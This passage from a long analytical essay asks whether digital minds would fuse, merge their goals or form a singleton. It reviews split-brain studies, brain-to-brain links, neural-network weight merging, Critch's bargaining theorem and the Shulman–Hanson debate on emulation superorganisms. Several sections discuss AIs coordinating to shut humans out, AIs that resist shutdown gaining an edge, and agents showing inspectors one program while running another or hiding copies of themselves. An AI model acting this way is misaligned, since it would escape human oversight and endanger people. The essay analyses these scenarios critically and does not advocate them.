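### Why joined minds might win

Sotala (2009), in a mailing-list message titled *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, offers a reason to expect that fusion would spread once it was possible. Sotala starts from the idea that a society processes information much as a brain does, and that societies which do it faster and better will out-compete the rest. Brains do it well partly because their parts share information at high bandwidth. Brain emulations could connect directly in the same way, and those that did would do better work than those that only talked. With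 enough bandwidth, they would begin to lose their individuality and meld. Copies of one person would have a head start, because a link that works for two of them should work for all of them, and because they can trust one another as they trust themselves.

In the 2012 paper, Sotala and Valpola also explain how quickly such an advantage could spread. A person with a rare talent may have no children, and a top lawyer's income does not create more lawyers with the same skill. But an emulation that earns well can rent more hardware and copy itself, or sell an employer the right to copy it. If one worker is a tenth of a percentage point better than the next and does not mind being copied, every employer might choose that one. A small advantage from joining would therefore be enough for joined minds to spread. The minds that joined would be those that did not care about preserving a separate identity,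 and that attitude would become common along with their skills.

The selection argument is sound if joining gives an advantage over the alternatives, and Sotala assumes that it does. His own example is the crew of an airliner. When flight control announces a new altitude, the other pilots begin to adjust while the captain is still acknowledging it. If the captain mishears, the co-pilot, who was also listening, supplies the number. The crew already does this by talking, and it catches the mistake because two people heard the message separately. More bandwidth would help to a point, but the example gives no reason to expect that the best crew would be a single mind. Joined minds would also have to outperform copies that share a purpose but think separately, like the superorganisms Shulman describes.

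Some minds would refuse to join. Sotala and Valpola mention people who want to keep their identity and people entrusted with others' secrets. Two minds that both want to promote communism might join and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could build a flawed mind to join a rival and damage it from inside. Refusals over identity would slow fusion only until the minds that accept had outgrown the rest. Sabotage is a harder problem for the argument because it harms the minds that join most readily.

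### Divided brains and joined twins

How many connections one mind needs is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from patients whose corpus callosum has been cut. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients who had a complete cut with one, BT, who kept about a centimetre at the rear end. The right half of the brain controls the left hand and processes the left side of the visual field, while speech in all four patients came from the left half. The researchers could therefore test whether information crossed between the halves by touching a finger on one hand and asking the patient to show the same place on the other, or by holding up fingers on one side and asking how many there were.

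The patients with a complete cut did well when one half of the brain could do the whole task and badly when information had to cross between the halves. One woman, TJ, located touches within a hand correctly 26 times out of 26, but only 4 times out of 30 when she had to answer with the opposite hand. She said she felt nothing when an object lay in her left hand, although that hand could locate touches perfectly. The researchers expected BT, whose surviving fibres connect visual areas, to pass on what he saw but fail at touch. Instead, he got 10 out of 10 touches right across hands and showed no sign of disconnection in any task. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, an imaging study that used data from the same group of patients, supports this result.

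This supports the case for fusion because it suggests that a link much thinner than the natural one can be enough. But the result comes from one man, and many of the tests had ten trials or fewer. BT had surgery about six years before the tests. An earlier patient who kept only the same rear section still had some disconnections, but doctors tested that patient within six months of the operation. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the brain needs time to reorganise around the remaining link, and that the link may have to exceed some minimum size. The delay fits Sotala and Valpola's expectation that integration would be slow. But the two halves of BT's brain had worked together for 22 years before the surgery, and two strangers' brains would have no such history.

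Researchers also disagree about whether the complete cut leaves two minds. According to the 2020 review *Split-Brain*, laboratory tests suggest that consciousness has divided, while the patients' daily behaviour, and what they and their families say, suggest one person. Other researchers had found patients who could respond with either hand to things shown on either side, even after a complete cut. Bekir and colleagues suspect that in those cases one half of the brain picked up outward cues from the other half's behaviour, and they saw nothing of the kind in their own patients. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient known as DDC was very poor at matching two pictures shown on opposite sides, though confident of his answers, yet he could combine the two sides when a task required slow, deliberate work. If it is this hard to tell how many minds remain after a cut, it would be no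 easier to tell how many there are in two newly linked brains.

Twins joined at the head come closest to two brains with a direct link. The Hogan twins' brains share a bridge between their thalami, which relay most sensory signals. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo says the twins report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts. He says one can control two arms and a leg, the other two legs and an arm, and they can switch between joint and separate control. Sebo was giving a talk and relaying what the twins say, not the results of controlled tests. If the reports are right, a direct link that has existed since before birth can pass on perceptions and even thoughts without producing one person. Sebo calls such minds "networked". The case cannot show whether a wider bridge would have merged the twins.

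### Signals sent between brains

Experimenters have also sent signals from one human brain to another. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014), six people played a computer game in which one person imagined a movement and a magnetic pulse stimulated another's motor cortex. In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (Stocco, Prat and colleagues, 2015), one person guessed what another was thinking of through questions and answers.

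The largest group that has worked on one problem this way had three members. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) tested five such groups on a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see whether a falling block needed turning, and a "receiver" who could not see this had to decide whether to turn it. Each sender answered by focusing on one of two lights flashing at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A magnetic pulse then made the receiver see a flash of light for "turn it" and no flash for "leave it". The senders saw the receiver's choice and could advise once more. The groups got 81.25% of the blocks right on average, against 50% for guessing.

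Each sender could therefore transmit at most one bit per round, or two in a whole game. To measure how much got through, Jiang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the sender's decision *s* and the receiver's decision *r*:

MI = Σ p(r,s) · log₂ [ p(r,s) / ( p(r) · p(s) ) ]

The score is 0 if the receiver's choices are unrelated to the sender's and 1 bit if they match perfectly. By design, the software reversed one sender's signals in 10 of the 16 games. The reliable senders scored 0.336 bits and the unreliable ones 0.051, and the receivers learned whom to trust. With so few games, the calculation tends to overstate the score, by an estimated 0.045 bits. That is small next to the reliable senders' score but accounts for nearly all of the unreliable senders' score.

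Bostrom roughly estimates that a single synapse carries 500 bits a second. If each fibre of the corpus callosum carried that much, the whole bundle would carry about 100 billion bits a second. The links in the human experiments carried far too little to show whether a wide link would fuse two minds. The receivers saw a flash and had to work out what it meant, as with any other signal.

Implants in animals carry more information. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes an experiment in which electrodes recorded a trained rat's motor cortex and stimulated a second rat's brain, so that the second rat learned to do the same task. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes two monkeys that shared control of a virtual arm, one controlling its horizontal position and the other its vertical position. Each monkey's brain came to respond less to the other's part of the task. The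 monkeys specialized, as two people sharing a task often do, and the setup could hardly have fused them because it recorded from their brains and sent nothing back.

### Counting minds

A theory of consciousness could in principle say how much connection it takes for two minds to become one, on a scale from a flash of light to 200 million nerve fibres. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives an unusually definite answer. It equates consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much more a system's parts constrain its past and future states together than they would separately. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when several candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

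Suppose engineers connect two brains with one artificial nerve fibre after another. At first each brain alone has a higher Φ than the pair, so there are two minds, each slightly affected by the other. At some point the pair's Φ exceeds that of either brain. By the exclusion rule, the two minds then cease to exist and a single new one begins, even though the last fibre was no different from the thousands before it. People talking to the pair might notice no change at that moment. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain, so the engineers could not predict when this would happen.

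*Differential Functionalism* (2026) proposes a different measure, based on how strongly a change in one part of a system affects the others, and applies it to pairs of neural networks small enough to calculate. The ten pairs had learned separately to read handwritten digits. The experiment fed the inner layer of each network into its partner, varied the strength of the connection, and tested each pair on ten inputs. At strengths up to 1, the measure counted two units in all 100 tests. At a strength of 2, it counted one unit in 96. If only one network fed the other, the two stayed separate at every strength. The theory says two units merge only when the coupling between them rivals the coupling within each, so these results illustrate the definition and are not independent evidence that minds work this way. If the definition is right, one-way links like the rats' could never fuse two minds.

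Bernal likewise put the boundary between minds where connections become sparse, but the connections between the two halves of an ordinary human brain are sparse. The cortex has some 16 billion neurons, and the corpus callosum has fewer than two fibres for every hundred of them. BT has only a fraction of those fibres. By Bernal's reasoning, the two halves of an ordinary brain should be separate people. A defender could reply that a few fibres can have large effects, which is probably true, but then the density of connections is a poor guide to where one mind ends.

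Many philosophers deny that there must be a definite number of minds. Sebo, who works on these questions with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, argues that parts, wholes and groups could all have minds at the same time, which contradicts the exclusion rule. He borrows Daniel Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity. An arm has a centre of gravity, and so do the person and a human pyramid, and which one matters depends on what we want to explain. Sebo adds that the number of minds depends on the theory of consciousness, since some theories allow only certain kinds of brains to be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson go further and argue that a system could fall between one person and several, so that no whole number is correct.

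If linked minds fused gradually, there would be no exact moment when two people became one, just as there is no exact day when a village becomes a town. There would still be an answer to whether either person can keep a secret from the other or change their mind alone, and that matters more for how the pair would behave than whether we count them as one mind or two.

### Networks that share weights

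We can examine some cases directly in machines. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Copies of one network can learn together. Each copy works through different material and calculates how its weights should change, a central program averages the changes, and every copy applies the average. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from what all of them saw. Sotala and Valpola wanted the exocortex to combine the changes from several trains of thought in very nearly this way. Genewein and colleagues note that the method depends on the copies being alike. Digital minds can also replay one another's recorded experience, but a record of another's choices may not be enough for learning to make decisions.

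These copies share all their long-term memory, but each has a separate conversation and is unaware of the others', so they meet half of the requirement for fusion. It is also unclear what would count as the individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a company may route successive steps of one conversation to different servers, so no single machine holds it. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the individual is the thread, the series of running copies that handle a conversation in turn. Jonathan Birch rejects this and the other candidates. He argues that only a transcript and similar weights connect one step to the next, which is too little to make a continuing person.

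Engineers can also merge several networks into one by training copies of a base model on different tasks and then combining the copies' weights. The simplest method is to average the weights number by number. The result is one model of the original size that ideally has all the copies' skills. Nothing similar is possible with human brains, because their connections do not match one to one.

Averaging can fail because a network's performance depends on its weights working together. Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a landscape, with errors as height. Training takes each copy down into a valley. The average lies between the copies, so if a ridge separates their valleys, the average lands on it, where errors are high. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), a paper on medical images, reports that plain averaging works well when the copies trained on the same data and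 breaks down when they trained on data from separate domains, even though their main parts started from the same base.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, found that copies merge better if their extra training covered material that the base model already knew fairly well. They treated mergeability as a property of each model. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) disputes that view and finds that what makes a pair compatible varies with the merging method. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that a pair that merges well by one method may fail by another. It warns that many of the reported gains shrink or disappear when researchers test whether the merged model can combine its skills in one task, which is the ability the economist and the physicist needed.

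Merging more models makes the result worse. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), every model lost substantial performance when researchers combined several at once, regardless of its size, its design or the merging technique. The paper concludes that large-scale merging is inherently limited. The losses were consistent, but that conclusion goes beyond the evidence because someone may invent a better technique. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested nine merging recipes on one small model, with a rule for success fixed beforehand. Six worked partly, including averaging four specialist models. Three failed, including adding a specialist's changes to a version of the model trained from a different random start.

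Across these studies, merging works best between models with a common origin that have learned similar things. This supports Sotala's guess that families of copies would join first. But near-copies also gain the least from joining, apart from saving the cost of running them separately, because each already knows most of what the others know. Developers who want one model with very different skills can more simply train it on all the material. A large AI system might then replace many smaller ones without any of them fusing.

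### Whether fusion would be good

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, addresses the separate question of whether people should want to fuse, and argues that perhaps they should. Danaher and Petersen distinguish rational unity, where a group shares beliefs, intentions and plans, from phenomenological unity, where its members share experiences such as sights and pains. Both come in degrees. A company has some rational unity and almost no phenomenological unity. They mainly defend the extreme case, in which members have dissolved into the group and have no separate moral value.

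They leave open whether hiveminds are possible now, but they think people are drifting towards them, since we eagerly take up technology that shares plans and experiences. They imagine an implant that sends a silent message to one's husband at a party, then one that lets a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. This is a forecast about demand, and the evidence for it is modest. People who share photographs choose which ones to share, and they may not want to give up that choice.

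Their case that fusion would be desirable begins with moral history. Europeans of the late 1700s widely accepted slavery and thought women should have fewer rights than men, so our commitment to the individual may be mistaken too. That is a reason to keep an open mind, and they also offer four considerations that favor fusion more directly.

One reason linked minds might fuse is the desire for intimacy. Friends and lovers try to get past the barriers between them, and joined minds would have none. Someone might object that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a looser hivemind could keep some individuality, and they doubt that intimacy requires separateness anyway. The first reply is more convincing, because a person who longs to be understood by someone else doesn't get that if there is no longer anyone else.

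They also point to problem-solving in modern science, which needs large teams and produces some papers that no single author fully understands. But those teams consist of separate people, so the example supports closer cooperation and leaves open whether shared experience would add anything.

Their third consideration is impartiality. The philosopher Derek Parfit found that he cared more about others once he stopped believing in a deep, separate self, and Buddhists have long taught something similar. Members of a hivemind would have no reason to favour themselves over each other, though they could still favour the hivemind over outsiders, as Stapledon's mad worlds did. Finally, Danaher and Petersen argue that a group could live a meaningful life as well as a person could, by doing good or finding out the truth, and perhaps for much longer.

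Critics have replied that individuality is not optional. Christine Korsgaard argues that the motives in one body have to settle on one plan of action, and Tim Christie argues that humans are physically separate organisms. Danaher and Petersen answer that both points hold only until technology changes, and Korsgaard and Christie accept this. Another objection is that communist regimes sacrificed individuals to the group with terrible results. Danaher and Petersen reply that those regimes wanted equality, not a group mind. Even so, the regimes treated the group's good as a reason to override its members, and connecting minds more closely would not remove that temptation.

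Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should join without consent. They compare joining that would end the individual to voluntary euthanasia, and they advise people to try moderate forms first. If Sotala's competitive argument is right, consent is harder to secure, because people who could not earn a living without joining would be agreeing under pressure. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict joining for that reason, but they doubt that such laws would have much effect if the advantages were large and joining were hard to police.

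## The case that separate agents would come to act as one

Separate minds could merge their goals without sharing thoughts. Wei Dai (2008) argued in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, that AIs would find this easier than companies do. Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts, and missing some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. Merging removes some of those costs but adds agency costs, the ongoing losses that arise when employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

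Two AIs could instead build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and give it everything they own and know. The new AI would have no interests beyond the agreed goal, so there would be no ongoing losses from conflicting interests. The builders would only have to check it while building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying an existing AI, which could presumably show an inspector one program and run another.

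He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. If the minds could not merge but could rewrite themselves, they might instead all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted outsider checking that each had done so. This process could stop short of a singleton, because once only two groups remained, there would be no outsider left to check them.

The economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property, and Hanson hoped that robots would protect human property under the same laws that kept the peace among themselves. Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, answered that AIs that can merge their goals would not need such laws. He also thought that an AI that lets humans shut it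 down or alter it could not merge with one that does not, and would be at a disadvantage if merging makes AIs more competitive. Both points depend on AIs being able to merge easily.

### What a merged agent would want

There is a mathematical reason for choosing a weighted average. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts to maximise on average. Suppose that agents A and B each have one, and that they must choose a joint policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A policy is efficient if no other policy would give one of them more without giving the other less. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, if A and B have the same beliefs about the world, every efficient policy maximises the expected value of

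w<sub>A</sub> · U<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub> · U<sub>B</sub>

for some pair of weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

The proof in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) can be drawn as a graph. Each policy is a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. A and B can toss a coin to choose between two policies, and the result lies on the line between the two points, so the points fill a shape with no dents. The efficient policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights on A's and B's utilities.

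The theorem does not determine the weights. A policy that serves only A is also efficient, as Critch points out, although B would never agree to it. Utility numbers also have no natural unit. If A multiplied all its numbers by a thousand, it would make the same choices, but its numbers would dominate the sum, so the two must agree on a scale before the weights mean anything.

Critch's main result concerns parties who disagree about the facts. An efficient machine must then judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it must change its priorities as it learns. At each step it maximises

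w<sub>A</sub> · P<sub>A</sub> · E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] + w<sub>B</sub> · P<sub>B</sub> · E<sub>B</sub>[U<sub>B</sub>]

Here P<sub>A</sub> is the probability A assigned in advance to what the machine has since observed, and E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] is the utility A would now expect. The party whose beliefs better predicted the observations gains weight.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An equal split would give each of them 20, so both prefer the bet.

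The formula produces this bet. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and halving it scores 10. A robot with fixed weights cannot make this bet because, except when options tie, it either always halves the cake or always gives it to the same person.

Dai's 2008 message ended with a note for specialists, in which the joint AI averages the parties' beliefs and, separately, their goals. That method would also fail here, because neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour itself, so a robot with one averaged set of beliefs would have no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. The efficient robot acts as if one party were right both about the facts and about whose interests count, and as if each observation were evidence about which party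 that is.

These shifts can become enormous over time. Suppose Alice thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening each day, Bob thinks 40%, and it happens on 60 of the next 100 days. Each day it happens multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each day it doesn't divides it by 1.5. Over the 100 days the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300, and the machine will then side with Alice in nearly every conflict. Bob accepted these terms because he expected the weight to shift toward him. A merger between agents who disagree about the facts may therefore end up pursuing mostly one party's goals, and the lasting mixture that Dai described would require them to agree on the facts.

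Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is unrealistic if they disagree only because Bob has seen things that Alice has not. Alice might then offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for the information. Critch leaves the terms of such a trade as an open problem.

### What merging adds to a treaty

Fighting destroys resources, which gives agents a reason to merge. Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units of a resource. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with 80, and both sides know that A would win with probability 0.9. A can therefore expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units from a war, and B can expect 0.1 × 80 = 8 units. Any split that gives A between 72 and 92 units is better for both of them than fighting.

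Making such a split last is harder. A and B might agree to roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, with A taking everything on nine of the faces. If nobody can enforce the result, A will accept it when it wins and attack when it loses, because a war worth 72 units to A is better than nothing. B then gets something only if it wins both the roll and the war, so its expected share is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 units, a tenth of what it would expect from going to war immediately. B could instead give up its claim in return for a payment, but once A controls everything it can take the payment back.

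Merging solves this problem because the joint successor holds all 100 units and wants what A and B agreed on, so no separate A remains that would gain by breaking the agreement. A reliable outside court could enforce the same splits without a merger. In this example, merging adds only enforcement, which is more useful when other ways of enforcing a treaty are less reliable. Human governments enforce treaties imperfectly through inspections, alliances and the threat of retaliation, and AIs may find better methods that stop well short of merging.

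Agreeing to merge does not settle how A and B split the total. John Nash, who founded the mathematical theory of bargaining, proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallback positions, which here gives A 82 units and B 18. But A could announce that it will take nothing less than 90, and B would still do better accepting 10 than falling back to 8. B could make a similar announcement. They have to agree on the split before they build the successor, so the successor cannot settle it for them.

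Even if they agree on an 82–18 split, they may not be able to express it as a pair of weights. Suppose each agent values every additional unit as much as the last. With equal weights, every split has the same total, so the successor has no preference among them. If A's weight is even slightly larger, the successor gives A everything. Similarly, if A wants paperclips, B wants mathematical proofs, and paperclips turn out to need far fewer resources, a successor with fixed weights might make only paperclips.

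A and B could get around this by choosing the weights in a single random draw, with an 82% chance of favouring A. Each then has the same expected payoff as under the split, although one of them ends up with nothing. Critch suggests slightly adjusting the utility functions so that each extra unit counts for a little less, which would let the successor choose a division in between.

The agents may also disagree about who would win. If B thinks it has an even chance, it will want at least 40 units, and A still wants at least 72, which together is more than the total available. In this example a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125%. Agents that can show each other their evidence would reach a deal more often, but some advantages, such as a surprise weapon, work only as long as they stay secret. B could commit to giving A more if an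 agreed check confirms that A has such a weapon, but A would still reveal that there is something to look for. Critch also notes that each party has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

Bargaining can also turn into extortion. Suppose B builds a weapon that makes war destroy 60 units instead of 20 and leaves its chance of winning unchanged. War is now worth only 36 units to A and 4 to B, so splitting the savings from avoiding war equally gives B 34 units, up from 18, even though B has made war worse for both sides. A could refuse on principle to pay for weapons that B built only to extract payment, which would remove B's reason for building them. But A would have to tell them apart from weapons that B built for defence, and B would always say they were defensive.

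Defenders of merging reply that capable agents would foresee the outcome of an arms race and agree to it at once instead of running the race. This may work for two agents that already know each other well, but an agent that expects to meet strangers still has a reason to arm beforehand. Critch adds that agents who do not understand these problems well enough could build a successor vulnerable to extortion.

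### Handing over to a successor

Two agents that distrust each other could merge in stages. They would agree on a design for a successor, build it where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. If each hands over 1% of its holdings at a time, an agent that stops halfway is ahead of the other by at most one instalment. It would also face both the other agent and a successor that already holds half of their combined resources.

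Sceptics object that if an honest superintelligence can prove its honesty, a dishonest one can fake the proof. The staged merger partly avoids this problem because the two agents inspect the successor instead of each other's motives. But the inspection has to be very good, because if A understands the design better than B does, A might hide a flaw in it, and B could lose everything it owned.

The shutdown is also hard to make safe, because whichever agent stays running after the other has stopped can go back on the deal. Software can cheat more easily than people, whose bodies make it hard for them to hide from the police. A program could leave copies of itself on computers all over the world or hide some of its resources. To rule this out, each agent would need to know nearly everything the other owned, and might have to give up most of its secrets before the bargaining began. Dai was right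 that a new mind is easier to check than an old one, but the old minds still have to prove that they have kept nothing back.

### Agents without a clear goal

All of this assumes that agents have utility functions to combine. Current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can read their goals directly from their weights. Any goals they have may be spread across the same weights as their knowledge and skills.

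A defender of merging can reply that the agents could combine their goals without writing them down, by finding the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and training a successor on a weighted average of the two evaluations. If some AIs have goals too entangled to separate, AIs with cleaner designs might merge and out-compete them. This second argument assumes that clean designs would be nearly as capable as entangled ones, and there is no evidence for this yet. The mergers of trained networks described in the previous section provide little support for the defender's case, because engineers carried them out to combine skills, without any bargaining between agents.

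There is also a more general argument that does not involve utility functions. Design and competition will eventually produce many more kinds of mind than evolution has. Some of these should be much better at coordinating than people, and the groups that coordinate best should do well. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has questioned the last step. Animals that cooperate avoid damaging fights, but natural selection also favors those that take the benefits of cooperation without cooperating in return. A reasonable reply is that the argument concerns cooperation kept mutual by some mechanism, such as a jointly built successor, but that mechanism then has to work well.

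Barnett's other objection is about timing. He expects AIs eventually to coordinate much better than people, but he thinks this ability is a matter of degree and will grow gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could respond before it went too far. He expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do, so perfectly united AIs would not be a problem for humans to solve. In the meantime, law and trade would keep working among agents of unequal power, because war harms even the strong.

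Gradual growth does not prevent AIs from eventually acting as one agent, so Barnett's argument is mostly about who will be in charge along the way. People could be in trouble long before AIs coordinate perfectly. European states fought one another for centuries, yet they divided up most of Africa with fairly little fighting among themselves. They did not become one state, but they coordinated well enough to exclude the people who lived there. AIs that coordinate only moderately well might similarly form a few large rival blocs that shut humans out of their agreements.

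### Superorganisms of copied workers

Copies of one mind start with the same goals, so they do not need to bargain over them. Shulman argues that groups of copied emulations would become superorganisms because members willing to die for the group would be much more productive.

Shulman's simplest example concerns short tasks. People work much better at some moments than at others, depending on tiredness, boredom and distraction. An emulation could save its state at its best moment. A copy of that state would then do each short job and accept deletion afterwards, which would free the computer for the next copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. For a longer job, a copy could learn the background, save itself again, and leave the separate parts to copies of the new state. Emulations that wanted to go on living would try to escape rather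 than accept deletion.

He expects a larger gain from experiments in education. A superorganism could teach a million copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on members who accept being failed experiments.

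Shulman thinks enough people would accept deletion for the first superorganisms to form. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deletion as like losing the memory of one evening, if a copy from last night carries on. Others might regard deletion as death and still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman recognises that the survey is only indirect evidence, because it asked about replacing a person, not about dying while a separate copy lives on. But a few willing people would be enough, since they can be copied without limit.

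Competition would spread superorganisms even if their advantage were small, as with the joined minds that Sotala and Valpola describe. Copying would push wages down until they only just covered the cost of hardware, so less productive lineages could no longer afford to run. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman suggests that an emulation economy might double every few weeks, so a country without a ban could soon gain an overwhelming economic and military lead.

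Shulman also imagines two powers, one of superorganisms and one of individuals who value their own lives. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Each individual would therefore face a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms could rebuild their numbers on new hardware, so for them the loss would be no worse than ordinary deletion. This would also help them in bargaining, because they could credibly threaten a war that the individuals could not bear.

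Shulman's superorganisms keep their copies' values from diverging by testing a saved state thoroughly, using each copy only briefly and then replacing it with a fresh one. The values of copies too far apart to replace one another would still drift (see the section on distance). In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the same argument to intelligent software in general, so it does not depend on anyone copying a brain successfully.

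Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. *Superintelligence 17* describes him as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that no single agent will take over. He pointed out that successful systems enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less on a large one. Values are more alike within one brain than within a species, and within a company than within a nation. He thought that a system could coordinate poorly even if its parts agreed perfectly on values, and that the parts of a large system tend to develop their own values as they adapt to local conditions. Finding and correcting those differences may take a lot of resources.

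Hanson also argued that ordinary contracts could bring most of the gains. Before being copied, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Farmers who could not grow enough food have long faced something similar. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent theft by copies of other people, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little. He conceded that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but saw no reason for this to lead to civilisation-wide organisations.

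Hanson's contracts are less convincing when a copy that agreed to end has to do so. He accepts that selection would favour emulations that end peacefully, which goes some way towards what Shulman describes. His stronger point is that a superorganism that keeps replacing its members with one saved state loses what each of them learned at work. There may be no way to combine many specialists' adaptations into one mind, and the state that is best on average could be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist. Shulman's method therefore suits short, repeatable work and would lose the most where workers improve by spending years on one kind of problem. How far superorganisms would take over depends on how much of the economy is each kind of work.

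### A singleton by treaty or by scale

Shulman's argument so far leads to several superorganisms that may still distrust one another. He proposes that they enforce treaties through joint inspection teams, with copies from every member superorganism on each team. Each team would run inside a program that protects its members from tampering and whose code anyone could read. Every inspector would see the same evidence and could raise the alarm independently. Inspectors would send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them. Regularly restoring the inspectors to their saved states would stop them from carrying military secrets home.

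Shulman thinks that, with enough teams of this kind, many superorganisms could form a global singleton. They would want one because unrestrained competition would push each of them to accept risky changes to its own mind, and colonists in space to use nearly all their resources to expand faster. Forming a singleton by treaty takes less agreement than merging goals, because the superorganisms keep their own purposes and only have to accept limits on how they pursue them.

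Bostrom bases his case for a singleton partly on history. People lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational companies, regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with one organisation at the top. The trend is fairly weak evidence. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, mainly because empires broke up. The new levels of organisation have also mostly left the lower ones in place, with their own goals, so the trend is much better evidence for a single authority than for a single set of goals.

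Bostrom also thinks people might come to want a singleton to solve problems that separate states cannot, such as arms races. A catastrophe could speed this up. Governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars, but neither became a singleton, so a future disaster would have to persuade governments to give up far more power than those wars did.

A singleton could also form without a treaty, through a moral code that spreads because its followers do better than outsiders. Bostrom imagines a code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose a trade between two followers is worth 3 to each of them, any other trade is worth 1, and following the code takes half a unit off a follower's gain from each trade. An outsider then gains by joining once more than a quarter of its trading partners are followers. Below that share the code dies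 out, and above it the code spreads to everybody. Agents must also be able to check who really follows the code, since an outsider would do best by pretending to.

The route by scale starts with one agent that gets far ahead. Bostrom thinks a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, could give its owner a large enough lead to stop everyone else from catching up. In his book *Superintelligence* he adds that an AI could keep growing past the size at which a company would get bogged down, because the AI's parts need not have interests of their own (see the section on economies of scale). No other agent has to agree, so the difficulties over splits and honest disclosure don't arise, but the lead must last long enough for its owner to use it.

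Surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to create, and might let it last forever by exposing every internal challenge. Cryptography might prevent a singleton that depended on strong central control. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) doubts the singleton hypothesis on more basic grounds, questioning its key assumption that a single stable agent could unify power and thought. This objection applies most to the route by scale, in which one agent must hold together as it grows, and less to a treaty among superorganisms, which can leave most of the thinking to its members.

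In an early mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom noted that the hypothesis does not specify which goals a singleton would have. One possible goal is to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion. He added that if the drawbacks or risks of creating a singleton look too great, informed resistance might reduce the chance that one forms.

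## The case that intelligence stays plural

Some writers think forecasts of a single superintelligent mind start from a mistaken idea of intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea that one titanic mind will improve itself to godlike powers "almost certainly wrong". All three work with a Google team that studies intelligence. They expect eight billion people to live among hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city".

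Evans and colleagues regard human intelligence as already a property of groups. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so in their view the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of group, not better brains. Language let each generation start from what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. Language models learn from the written record of all this, so Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step and expect it to be social too.

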